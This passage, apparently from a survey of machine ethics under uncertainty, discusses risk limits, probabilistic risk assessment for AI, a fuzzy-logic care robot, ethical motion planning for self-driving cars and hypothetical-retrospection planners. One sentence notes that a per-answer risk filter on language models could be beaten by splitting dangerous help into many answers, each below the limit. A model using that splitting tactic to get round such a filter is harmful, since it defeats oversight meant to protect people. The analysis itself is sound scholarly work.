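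Now suppose that a second skier threatens another ten people. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, shooting either one is within the limit. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784,

or 7.84%. The rule permits each shot but forbids the two together. A household robot would face the same problem if it looked after two patients and could save each by taking insulin from a different neighbour, at a 4% risk to that neighbour's life.

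Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that prohibitions of this kind protect individuals, so the limit applies to the risk that each person faces. Neither neighbour faces more than a 4% risk, even though the chance that at least one of them dies is 7.84%. The reply works well for two neighbours but is harder to accept for a hundred, when the chance of at least one death is about 98%. A defender can accept even this result, as societies do when they build roads knowing that someone will die on them.

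Another reply is to apply the limit to a whole plan instead of to each act. The robot could then help only one of its two patients, although the other needs insulin just as badly. Designers would also have to decide where one plan ends and the next begins. If a plan covered the robot's whole working life, the robot would soon reach the limit and have to stop helping anyone.

A third possibility is to drop the limit and give a wrongful death a large but finite weight, like the *w* in Hal's calculation. If each act is worth its risk, so are both together, provided their benefits and risks are additive. This removes the contradiction, but also the absolute prohibition, since a large enough benefit could now justify any risk.

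Counting the risk to each person seems the most workable of these rules for a machine, as long as it keeps a record of its past acts. If it checked each act separately, it could take Carla's supply in small portions, each within the limit, until she had none. The size of the limit is still a moral choice, since Hal may take the insulin under a 30% limit but not under a 5% limit.

### Missing scenarios and uncertain numbers

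A poor event tree can mislead even people who agree on every moral input. One common fault is a missing scenario. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that reactor risk assessments considered only damage to the core, although the used fuel stored in pools at the same plants was also a serious hazard. Kaplan and Garrick recommended adding a category for scenarios nobody had thought of. This is honest, but someone has to estimate its probability without knowing what the category contains.

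Hal's tree has a gap of this kind. In the longer version of the dilemma, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house and having to wait without insulin. If he tries to take the insulin, adding this branch to the simple tree raises his chance of dying from 0.25 to about 0.37 and lowers Carla's from 0.25 to 0.20, so the expected number of deaths rises from 0.50 to about 0.57.

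Treating dependent failures as independent causes a different error. The fault tree for Carla's death multiplied her chance of needing a dose by her chance of not finding one elsewhere. But a sudden illness might both make her need insulin and stop her from going out to get it. If the two always happened together, her risk would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. Hal's and Carla's deaths are also linked in the model. If the deaths were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, but the model gives 0.10. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, so it does not reveal this error.

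Many events also lack a record from which to estimate a probability. Nobody has counted, for example, how many people in Hal's position die in each hour. Analysts then have to rely on judgement, but they can test how much their conclusion depends on it. With the other figures fixed, taking the insulin has the lower expected total if Hal's hourly chance of dying is above about 0.29. The conclusion is therefore the same whether that chance is 0.5 or 0.7, but it reverses at 0.1.

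### Assessing the risks of AI systems

All three problems are severe when the system being assessed is an AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reactor methods do not transfer directly. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never imagined, and new training can change its behaviour after the assessment. The harm may then spread through society.

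Wisakanto and colleagues make three main changes to the method:

- To avoid missing hazards, assessors work systematically through aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, instead of starting from a list of familiar dangers.
- They trace the path from each aspect to a possible harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
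- They divide complex scenarios into parts that are easier to estimate, compare them with reference examples and record every assumption.

Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because nobody knows enough to give precise probabilities. To assess whether a system might gain access to private information, for instance, they would combine an analysis of possible attacks with tests of which ones succeed. They then use a workbook to compile the estimates into a report card.

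Broad bands work for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but they would not help Hal, because his chances of dying, 0.84 and 0.25, would both fall in the band from 0.1 to 1.

The framework assesses AI systems and does not make moral choices for them. Its report card goes to the people who decide whether to develop or release a system. They consider its estimates alongside other evidence and apply their own standards of acceptable risk.

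### A care robot that acts on risk levels

In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) give that last step to the machine as well. They use the dilemma from MedEthEx, in which a competent adult refuses medicine. A care robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It chooses according to a calculated level of risk to the patient's health.

The robot starts with two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the patient's condition and one for the patient's mental state. In *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, Dyoub and Lisi had proposed that a doctor provide the severity score and that the robot judge the mental state from conversation, movement and facial expressions.

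Their system uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A severity of 3.5, for example, can count as partly low and partly medium. The table gives the initial rules for determining the level of risk.

| Severity of condition | Good mental state | Average mental state | Bad mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
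| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0.7 and 0.9, which expresses its authors' confidence in it. Several rules can partly apply at once, and the system merges their results into one percentage.

That percentage rates how worried the robot should be, according to rules that experts wrote. It is not a probability, so the 35% risk that the 2024 version gave for a patient with a severity of 3.5 and a mental state of 2 does not mean that 35 in 100 such patients would come to harm. The system lists no scenarios and estimates no frequencies, which leaves all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions unanswered.

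Those rules contain moral judgements. The ethicists behind MedEthEx would accept the religious patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic. Under these rules, the same patient would be rated high for severity and good for mental state, so the risk would be medium and the robot would try again later. The system has no input for the patient's reasons. Dyoub and Lisi say designers should concentrate on identifying ethical risks and not on the theories behind them, but rules written with more regard for autonomy would give a different answer from the same facts.

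The 2026 version makes some of this visible by labelling each rule with the principles behind it. When a rule applies, the system multiplies the rule's strength by its certainty factor and adds the result to each principle's score. If the rule for high risk applies with strength 0.9 and has a certainty factor of 0.9, it adds 0.81 to both the score for doing good and the score for avoiding harm. A hospital could use these scores to find the rule it disagrees with. But the scores depend on the labels and do not show that a rule serves its principles well.

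Dyoub and Lisi check the rules in two ways. One is to look for structural faults, meaning rules that are missing, contradictory, circular or redundant. This is useful, but it might not catch a rule that assigns the wrong risk level. For example, the 2024 rules rated a severe condition as "very high" risk if the patient's mental state was average but only "high" if it was bad, which seems to be the wrong way round.

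The other check compares the system with what people would expect it to do. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) used a single set of expectations, while the newer version has three, for a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. All three included the long-term consequences of refusing the medicine, which the rules had left out, so Dyoub and Lisi added them to the rules. They then tried a case in which the system calculated a risk of 63.1% and recommended trying again now.

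| Point of view | Expected action at 63.1% | Agreement required | Agreement reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Try again later | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Clinician | Try again now | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Hospital ethics board | Try again later | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The recommendation failed all three tests, including the clinician's, although the clinician expected the same action. The clinician wants the robot to try again at once when the risk is at least 60%, the ethics board when it is above 70% and the patient advocate only when it is above 80%. Calculating the risk is not enough to choose between these limits.

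To improve agreement, Dyoub and Lisi propose raising the certainty factors of some rules, for example from 0.7 to 0.9 for trying again later at medium risk. This fits the system to the expectations used to test it, so new cases would be needed to show whether it had improved. One of the proposed changes also appears to be insufficient. The patient advocate required a score above 0.70 for accepting one refusal, and the system gave 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi calculate that raising a certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9 brings the score to 0.72, but they leave out the certainty factor of the rule that selects the action, which is 0.88. Including it lowers the score to about 0.63, still below the required 0.70.

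The standard for passing is also lenient, because the system has to satisfy only one of the three points of view in each case, and which one can vary between cases. A robot could follow the clinician with one patient and the patient advocate with the next, and Dyoub and Lisi would count both decisions as valid. This respects disagreement between the three points of view, but the two patients could reasonably complain of unequal treatment.

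Dyoub and Lisi acknowledge that the system depends on the experts who write its rules and that the number of rules can grow quickly. Two inputs with three levels each have 9 combinations, while ten such inputs have 59,049. Dyoub and Lisi have not yet compared the system's decisions with those of expert panels on realistic cases. A related framework, *ff4ERA* (2025), scores several kinds of ethical risk and gives each a weight, which adds another moral input.

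They also suggest using their system to supervise language models, by blocking or flagging any answer whose risk exceeds a limit. They have not tested this, and it would raise Jackson and Smith's problem again. If the filter judged each answer separately, a user could get dangerous help from a series of answers that each stayed below the limit.

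## How self-driving cars can share out risk

A self-driving car changes other people's risks whenever it moves, even on an uneventful journey. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving away from the cyclist does the opposite.

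Much of the debate about self-driving cars has concerned unavoidable crashes, in which the software must choose whom to hit. Those cases are rare, and they leave out probability. Ordinary driving is a more detailed test of risk-based moral choice, because a small change of path alters the chance of a collision and the likely injuries differently for each person nearby.

Manufacturers have considered these choices too. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe Google patents for comparing a car's possible actions by expected value. Another Google patent covers shifting a car sideways in its lane, away from a truck and towards a smaller vehicle.

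### From possible paths to a choice

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented what they believed was the first planner to put a European Commission expert group's ethical recommendations into practice. It repeats four steps throughout a journey:

1. Generate many trajectories, which are paths the car could follow over the next short period, and calculate the risk that each one poses to each road user.
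2. Rule out any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as an acceptable one remains.
3. Calculate a cost for each remaining trajectory.
4. Begin the trajectory with the lowest cost, then plan again.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and the planner works out the collision probability from that. Harm runs from 0 to 1:

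H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

Here Δv is how much the collision would change the road user's speed, c_area depends on where the impact occurs, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

The change in speed depends on mass. If a 1,500 kg car collides with a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The collision therefore has a much higher harm value for the cyclist.

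The harm model leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. It is based on the probability of a serious injury or worse, so it does not rank death against lifelong disability, but treating all such injuries alike is itself a moral choice.

If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind. If every available trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner chooses the one with the least risk, regardless of comfort or travel time, so it always has an option. But the limit applies to each planned trajectory separately, so it does not cap the total risk to a cyclist whom hundreds of cars overtake. This is the problem of repeated acts again.

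### Four ways of counting risk

When acceptable trajectories exist, the cost of each one combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight. If n road users face risks R₁ to Rₙ, the four terms are:

- total risk, J_B = ΣRᵢ / n, which is the average risk
- equality, J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2), which is the average difference between two road users
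- worst harm, J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ with γ ≥ 1, which depends on the most severe possible injury, however unlikely it is
- responsibility, J_R = ΣrᵢRᵢ with rᵢ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to create them

The first term is utilitarian. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the third to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.

Suppose a car must choose between two trajectories that affect three road users. One spreads the risk evenly, and the other puts all of it on one person.

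| | Even trajectory | Uneven trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to the three road users | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0.045 |
| Total risk (J_B) | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Equality (J_E) | 0 | 0.030 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The uneven trajectory is better on total risk alone. Adding the equality term with equal weight changes the choice to the even one, and an equality weight just over a sixth of the weight on total risk would be enough to make that change.

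A large equality weight can count against making one person safer, even when nobody else's risk changes. Suppose the car could lower one of the three equal risks from 0.02 to 0.01 without affecting the others. The average risk would fall from 0.02 to 0.0167, but the equality term would rise from 0 to 0.0067. With equal weights, the sum of these two terms would rise from 0.02 to 0.0233, which counts against the change. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Keeping the equality weight below half the weight on total risk avoids the problem, whatever the number of road users.

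The worst-harm term can outweigh both. Suppose the 0.045 comes from a 0.05 chance of a collision with harm 0.9, while the worst harm on the even trajectory is 0.2. Geisslinger and colleagues include the exponent γ because the term ignores probabilities, which are usually low. Yet even with γ = 10, the term adds about 0.35 to the cost of the uneven trajectory and almost nothing to that of the even one. It would add the same 0.35 if the chance of the collision were one in a million. The value of γ is therefore as much a moral choice as the weights are.

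### The test in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The 2,000 scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. All the ethical principles had equal weight.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Taking risk into account lowered the risk for everyone. The ethical planner left other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, with clearly lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the risks to the car were similar. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as moving risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and they found that it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists more than it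 raised the risk to the car. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision injures them more severely.

The results were weaker for harm in simulated collisions. Across all of them, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The discrepancy matters because harm in accidents is a more independent check than estimated risk. The researchers scored the planner with the same risk estimates it had used to choose trajectories, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected.

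The test left out the responsibility term. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the term could not have influenced their behaviour.

### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reused the terms for total risk, equality and worst harm in a system that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). During training in a simulator, the system earned rewards for keeping up its speed and making progress, but they limited the ethical cost it could accumulate. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 new ones.

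They also trained a selfish version, whose cost included only the car's own risk, and a standard system with no such cost. The table gives the average risks; a lower cost limit is stricter.

| System | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
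| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

The ethical version posed less risk to others at every limit, and at the two stricter limits it was also safer for the car. In one scene, the standard system tried to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the ethical version stayed behind. The ethical cost gave cyclists no extra weight, and both systems used the same penalty for hitting a cyclist, which was larger than the penalty for hitting another vehicle.

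The averages make the differences between the ethical and selfish versions look more certain than they are, because results varied widely from scene to scene. The results also depended on the design. In a simpler version without a memory of recent events, training with the ethical cost left others at higher risk than training with the selfish cost, at all three limits. The learned system is also harder to inspect than the 2022 planner, because it uses the cost terms only in training. The 2022 planner calculates every term whenever it chooses, so an engineer can see which one was decisive.

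Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the same manoeuvre can carry different risks from different road users' perspectives. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has room to pull in, but the other driver does not know it is coming. Their planner estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements and includes this when calculating the risk to those users.

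In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced the car's risk against everyone else's exposed the car to 7.5–8.7% more risk than a planner that minimised only the car's risk, but it cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. A third planner, which considered only other people's risk, produced the highest total risk because it exposed the car to so much danger.

The balanced planner merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict the car, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap when they could not. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage.

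They criticise the 2022 planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view and say it ignores differences in severity and uncertainty. The criticism about uncertainty is fair, but the one about severity seems mistaken, because the 2022 harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different values for the same collision.

Other critics, including Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected to the planner's use of moral philosophy. By Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the objections are that the planner takes some principles out of context and that some principles can directly oppose each other. The three-person example shows such a conflict. A weighted sum will always produce an answer, but the choice of weights must be justified separately.

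### Should careless people get less protection?

The responsibility term is the most contentious part of the 2022 planner. A road user can acquire responsibility in three ways:

- by breaking a traffic rule, which the planner infers when a collision would happen outside the area that the person could legally reach
- by using a heavy motor vehicle, which brings more danger into traffic than walking or cycling does
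- by having had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash

Geisslinger and colleagues include it because they think fairness requires people to bear more of the risks they create, and because they worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars on purpose, knowing the cars will stop.

As a safeguard, everyone's responsibility stays below 1, and the responsibility term (J_R) has the same weight as total risk (J_B). This should prevent the planner from endangering a careless person for no benefit. The formula as printed does not guarantee this, because it divides total risk, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. With three road users, J_B includes a third of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.5, J_R subtracts half of that person's risk, so on these two terms, putting that person in more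 danger would lower the cost. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would correct the error.

Even a correct formula needs facts that a car rarely has. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is fleeing an attacker. Under most definitions, blame depends on what people knew and what would have happened to them if they had acted differently, but the planner detects only where they are and how they move. A small child running after a ball would look the same to it as an adult ignoring the rules.

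The planner's response to careless crossing may also be disproportionate. In many places, courts punish it with a fine at most, and only after hearing the person's side, whereas the planner would immediately raise the person's chance of injury. Deterrence might still justify this if it prevented enough accidents, but people would have to know about the policy and change their behaviour because of it, and the simulations could not test that. The case for giving less weight to people in heavy vehicles is stronger, because a car can identify a truck reliably and the truck's occupants already have better protection.

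### Who sets the weights, and what surveys can settle

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to agree on, and thought that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. In his dissertation, Geisslinger obtained weights from a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Governments already make similar choices indirectly, since every speed limit trades some safety for shorter journeys.

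Leaving the choice to manufacturers is dangerous because a company that wants to sell cars has a reason to favour the people inside them. Earlier research found that people approve of cars that minimise total harm but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers at all costs.

Krügel and Uhl's survey suggests that this conflict may be milder in ordinary traffic. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and asked them to choose one of 99 positions for the car. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two positions for each extra passenger.

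Participants made much the same choice when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. A follow-up with about 100 of them showed that nearly all understood this. The choice was hypothetical, so Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating the study with participants' own money at stake.

Other surveys show how much answers depend on the question. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people's preferred action changes considerably depending on whether they answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports that people are more willing to save pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk is higher. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a study in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and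 brake by default, even when another action would have had a better outcome.

Surveys can therefore show which policies the public would accept and whether people still accept them as passengers. Krügel and Uhl think surveys might also help justify the risks a car imposes. On one view, imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it, and an algorithm trained on a representative sample's judgements could count as a form of agreement. But an average is a weak substitute for consent, because someone who wanted the car in the middle has not agreed to the position that others chose. The sample also covered only people aged 18 to 69, so it left out children and the oldest pedestrians.

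A public vote would have more authority than a survey. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the people have to make these decisions, whether they like it or not. Voters would still need to know whether they were choosing for one car or for all self-driving cars.

### One driver or a whole fleet

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) shows that how a self-driving car should handle risk can depend on whom it makes decisions for. The car might stand in for the person who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars at once. Thoma calls this uncertainty about whom a machine represents the moral proxy problem.

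In her example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it may hit that person. If it changes lanes, it has a smaller chance of crashing into a car carrying two people. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 2 |
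| Expected deaths in one case | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 cases | 300 | 200 |

Thoma expects that many drivers, even after careful thought, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. This is risk aversion, which means accepting a worse average result to avoid the worst possible one. She considers it neither irrational nor immoral in a single case.

Staying in lane out of caution seemed reasonable for one driver, but for a designer who must settle 100,000 independent cases at once, it would mean about 100 additional deaths. Always changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250 deaths, while always staying in lane will almost certainly cause more than that. The chance that changing lanes would cause more deaths than staying in lane is roughly 1 in 10,000.

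Engineers usually design machines to maximise expected value, which makes the machines neutral about risk. According to Thoma, engineers who do this adopt the fleet's point of view, often without noticing. In a shorter essay, Thoma points out that projects that collect public judgements about single dilemmas adopt the point of view of the individual case instead, and would probably find some risk aversion.

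Thoma's problem differs from ordinary failures of coordination. In *Stop at red?*, Lopez-Miguel (2023) considers a car that could safely run a red light at an empty junction. If every car did this, crossing on green would become dangerous, so all drivers have a reason to accept a common rule. In Thoma's example, no car's choice affects the danger in any other case, and a risk-averse driver gains nothing in that situation from the fleet's policy.

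One response is to let owners choose their car's attitude to risk. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and it seems unfair to hold owners responsible for choices they would have rejected. But this would lead to more deaths overall. A compromise would let owners decide only how much additional risk to accept for themselves, and apply a common rule to the risks they impose on others.

Another response is to side with the designer, whose decision covers thousands of cases. Luck also partly determines which cars meet a stumbling pedestrian, so holding individual owners responsible would be arbitrary. But this approach gives companies or governments control over choices that drivers used to make, and some owners would have to live with a death that their own judgement would have avoided. Sharing responsibility between owners and designers does not remove the problem, because the car still has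 to follow one policy.

The conflict is smaller for people who think about their own safety. Someone who is as likely to be the person at the roadside as one of the two passengers is safer if every car changes lanes. But over 100,000 cases, the policy would spare 300 people at the roadside and kill 200 people in cars, so it would shift risk from people who mostly walk to people who mostly drive. Thoma sets aside such differences between people to isolate the attitude to risk, but a regulator would have to consider them.

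The argument for risk neutrality also assumes that the probabilities are right. Good and bad luck cancel out across a large fleet, but an error in software that every car shares does not. If the true chance of a crash when changing lanes were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the policy of changing lanes would cause 400 deaths, 100 more than staying in lane. A designer could therefore accept Thoma's reasoning about the fleet and still be cautious about changing lanes until there was good evidence that the true figure was below 0.15%, the point at which the two policies would cause the same number of deaths.

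## Combining the methods in one decision

A planner that adds every risk into one total can choose a sensible path and still leave its designers with little justification to offer the person it injures. *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007) addresses this problem with a procedure for judging a choice by looking back on it from each of its possible outcomes. The decision-maker takes the outcomes and their probabilities from a risk assessment, then considers at each outcome whether they should have chosen differently.

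### Looking back from each outcome

People seldom justify an accident by appealing to the expected value of the policy that led to it. Hansson observes that a company responsible for an accident rarely calls it an acceptable part of a policy that was beneficial overall. The company usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else.

In hypothetical retrospection, a person imagines the main ways a choice could turn out and asks whether the choice would be morally acceptable looking back from each outcome. Unlike ordinary regret, this judgement uses the person's present values and only the information available at the time of the choice. Someone who declined a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, although the decision was right on the evidence they had.

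In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building but not a much more expensive sprinkler system. If no fire breaks out, the owner can defend the alarm because a fire was possible. If one does, the owner can defend going without sprinklers because a fire was unlikely and their cost would have ruled out other investments.

The person should choose an option that is acceptable from every viewpoint. If there is none, Hansson looks for the viewpoint from which each option is hardest to defend, and chooses the option a with the lowest value of

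maxᵥ f(a, v).

Here f(a, v) is how seriously option a violates moral requirements from viewpoint v, given what the person knew when choosing. The procedure does not supply f, so it is a moral input.

One objection is that imagining the future adds nothing if it relies on present values and information. Hansson replies that hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and draws attention to who exposes whom to a risk. This is plausible for people, whose attention wanders. A program gains nothing from vividness, so any benefit must come from the rule it uses to compare options.

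Comparing the risks of the two choices is easier than working out a full counterfactual. If Hal takes the insulin and dies, nobody can say whether he would have lived if he had waited. His choice is still defensible, because waiting had a 0.84 chance of killing him and taking the insulin had only a 0.25 chance.

### Arguments that attack one another

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the procedure into a program with four steps:

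1. List the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, construct an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Let an argument for action A attack an argument for action B if B's outcome violated a moral principle that A's did not, and B was also more likely than A to violate it.
4. Add up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments come under attack. The total is the action's chance of justified regret, and the program chooses the action with the lowest total.

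Kolker and colleagues illustrate the method with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 0.5 chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, someone could object that research might have saved lives and was more likely to do so. If it chooses research and the research fails, someone could object that the beauty product would at least have been useful, but this objection does not succeed because research had the better prospects when the company chose. Research therefore has no chance of justified regret, while the beauty product is certain to lead to it.

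The 2023 test case was an automated university library. A student is revising on the night before an exam, and other students' borrowing records point to a helpful book. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54 but would misuse the records. When only passing mattered, the program recommended the book. After Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing data, the program did not recommend it. Recommending the book was certain to break that rule, so it had a regret of 1, while not recommending it had a regret of 0.7, the chance that the student would fail.

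Applying the same steps to the simple version of the Lost Insulin gives the following results.

| Principles, equally ranked | Regret if Hal takes it | Regret if Hal waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 0 | 0.84 | Take |
| Protect Hal, protect Carla | 0.25 | 0.84 | Take |
| Protect Hal, protect Carla, never steal | 1.00 | 0.84 | Wait |

The last row shows a weakness. If an action is certain to break a rule and an alternative is certain to respect it, the action has a regret of 1. It can therefore never do better than tie, however minor the rule and however much good the action would do.

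The program also differs from Hansson's rule by adding up probabilities instead of comparing the worst cases. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of an indefensible broken promise and another has a 1% chance of an indefensible death. The program would choose the second plan because regret is less likely. Under Hansson's rule, it would choose the first if the death is the more serious violation.

### Plans and ranked theories

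A single choice is often only the start of a plan, so in their 2025 paper Kolker and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions, in which each action leads to a new situation with some probability. Their planner first discards any plan that is worse than another on at least one moral consideration and better on none. It then constructs an argument from each complete history that a remaining plan could produce. The method now counts regret separately under each moral theory, so the total can exceed 1.

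Stakeholders can also rank the theories, so that an objection based on a lower-ranked theory has no effect if the plan is better under a higher-ranked one. The planner can also pursue a practical goal within a budget. Without a limit, a program managing a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company went bankrupt.

The test was a longer version of the Lost Insulin, with a delivery due in 200 minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute period, and Carla has a 0.1 chance if he takes hers. He may also try to pay her.

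| Ranking | Choice | Regret | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life equal | Take | 0.109 | 52.2 ms |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 | 53.0 ms |
| Hal's life first | Take | 0 | 66.4 ms |
| Both lives and a ban on theft equal | Take | 0.237 | 70.2 ms |
| Hal's life and a ban on theft without compensation first, Carla's life second | Take and leave the larger payment | 0.147 | 77.0 ms |

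The story's probabilities explain most of these figures. Hal has a 0.8 chance of avoiding arrest and a 0.4 chance of surviving each of the two ten-minute steps to the insulin, so he gets it with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. Banning theft raises the regret by that amount, from 0.109 to 0.237. If compensation excuses the theft, the larger payment is enough with probability 0.7, so theft adds only 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038, to the original 0.109, giving 0.147. The 0.109 seems to be the chance that Carla dies, which should have dropped out of the last row, where her life ranks second.

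Kolker and colleagues attribute the regret in the first row to outcomes in which Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. Under their own rule, the regret should come from Carla's death instead, because taking the insulin gave Hal his best chance of living.

The ban on theft makes little difference here because Hal usually dies before he can steal anything. In the simple version he is certain to steal, and the same equal ranking gives a regret of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for taking the insulin and 0.84 for waiting. The verdict changes to waiting because the method counts a theft as heavily as a death. A plan should not become easier to justify because it is less likely to work. Ranking both lives above the ban would prevent this.

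Ranking can also remove a useful warning. When regret is above zero, every available plan has something against it, and a designer could use this as a trigger for calling in a person. When either life was ranked first, regret fell to zero, although Hal and Carla were in as much danger as before.

Computing time generally rose with the number of theories but stayed below a tenth of a second on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially as problems get larger. If every step of a plan had two possible results, 20 steps would produce about a million histories. They recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. For larger problems, they suggest sampling the histories or looking only a few steps ahead.

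### Where past cases could enter

Neither program uses precedents, but a designer could add them at three points. The first is the list of principles. The case of the hiker who broke into a cabin would suggest including compensation and the lack of a safe alternative.

The designer could also use precedents to check a finished verdict. If the planner's verdict was that Hal should wait even though Carla had plenty of insulin, it would contradict the cabin case, and the designer could look for a mistake in the ranking.

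The third use is to set severities, such as *w*, which is how much a death that Hal imposes on Carla counts relative to his own. If *p* is her chance of dying, taking the insulin is better when *w* is below 0.59/*p*. A precedent that permitted taking it at *p* = 0.1 would imply *w* is below 5.9, and one that forbade taking it at *p* = 0.5 would imply *w* is above 1.18. More verdicts could narrow the range, but people would still have to supply them.

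Some designs already combine cases with other methods. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an elder-care robot by Ramanayake and Nallur that normally follows fixed rules. It uses cases based on expert knowledge to challenge a rule and can break the rule temporarily if the circumstances justify it.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues, 2024) combines more methods in a design for military triage, where medics disagree and have little time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. For each possible decision, the system simulates what might follow, estimates unknown facts from probabilities and applies quick rules of thumb. It stores the results with past cases and justifies a decision by listing the factors for and against it with their weights.

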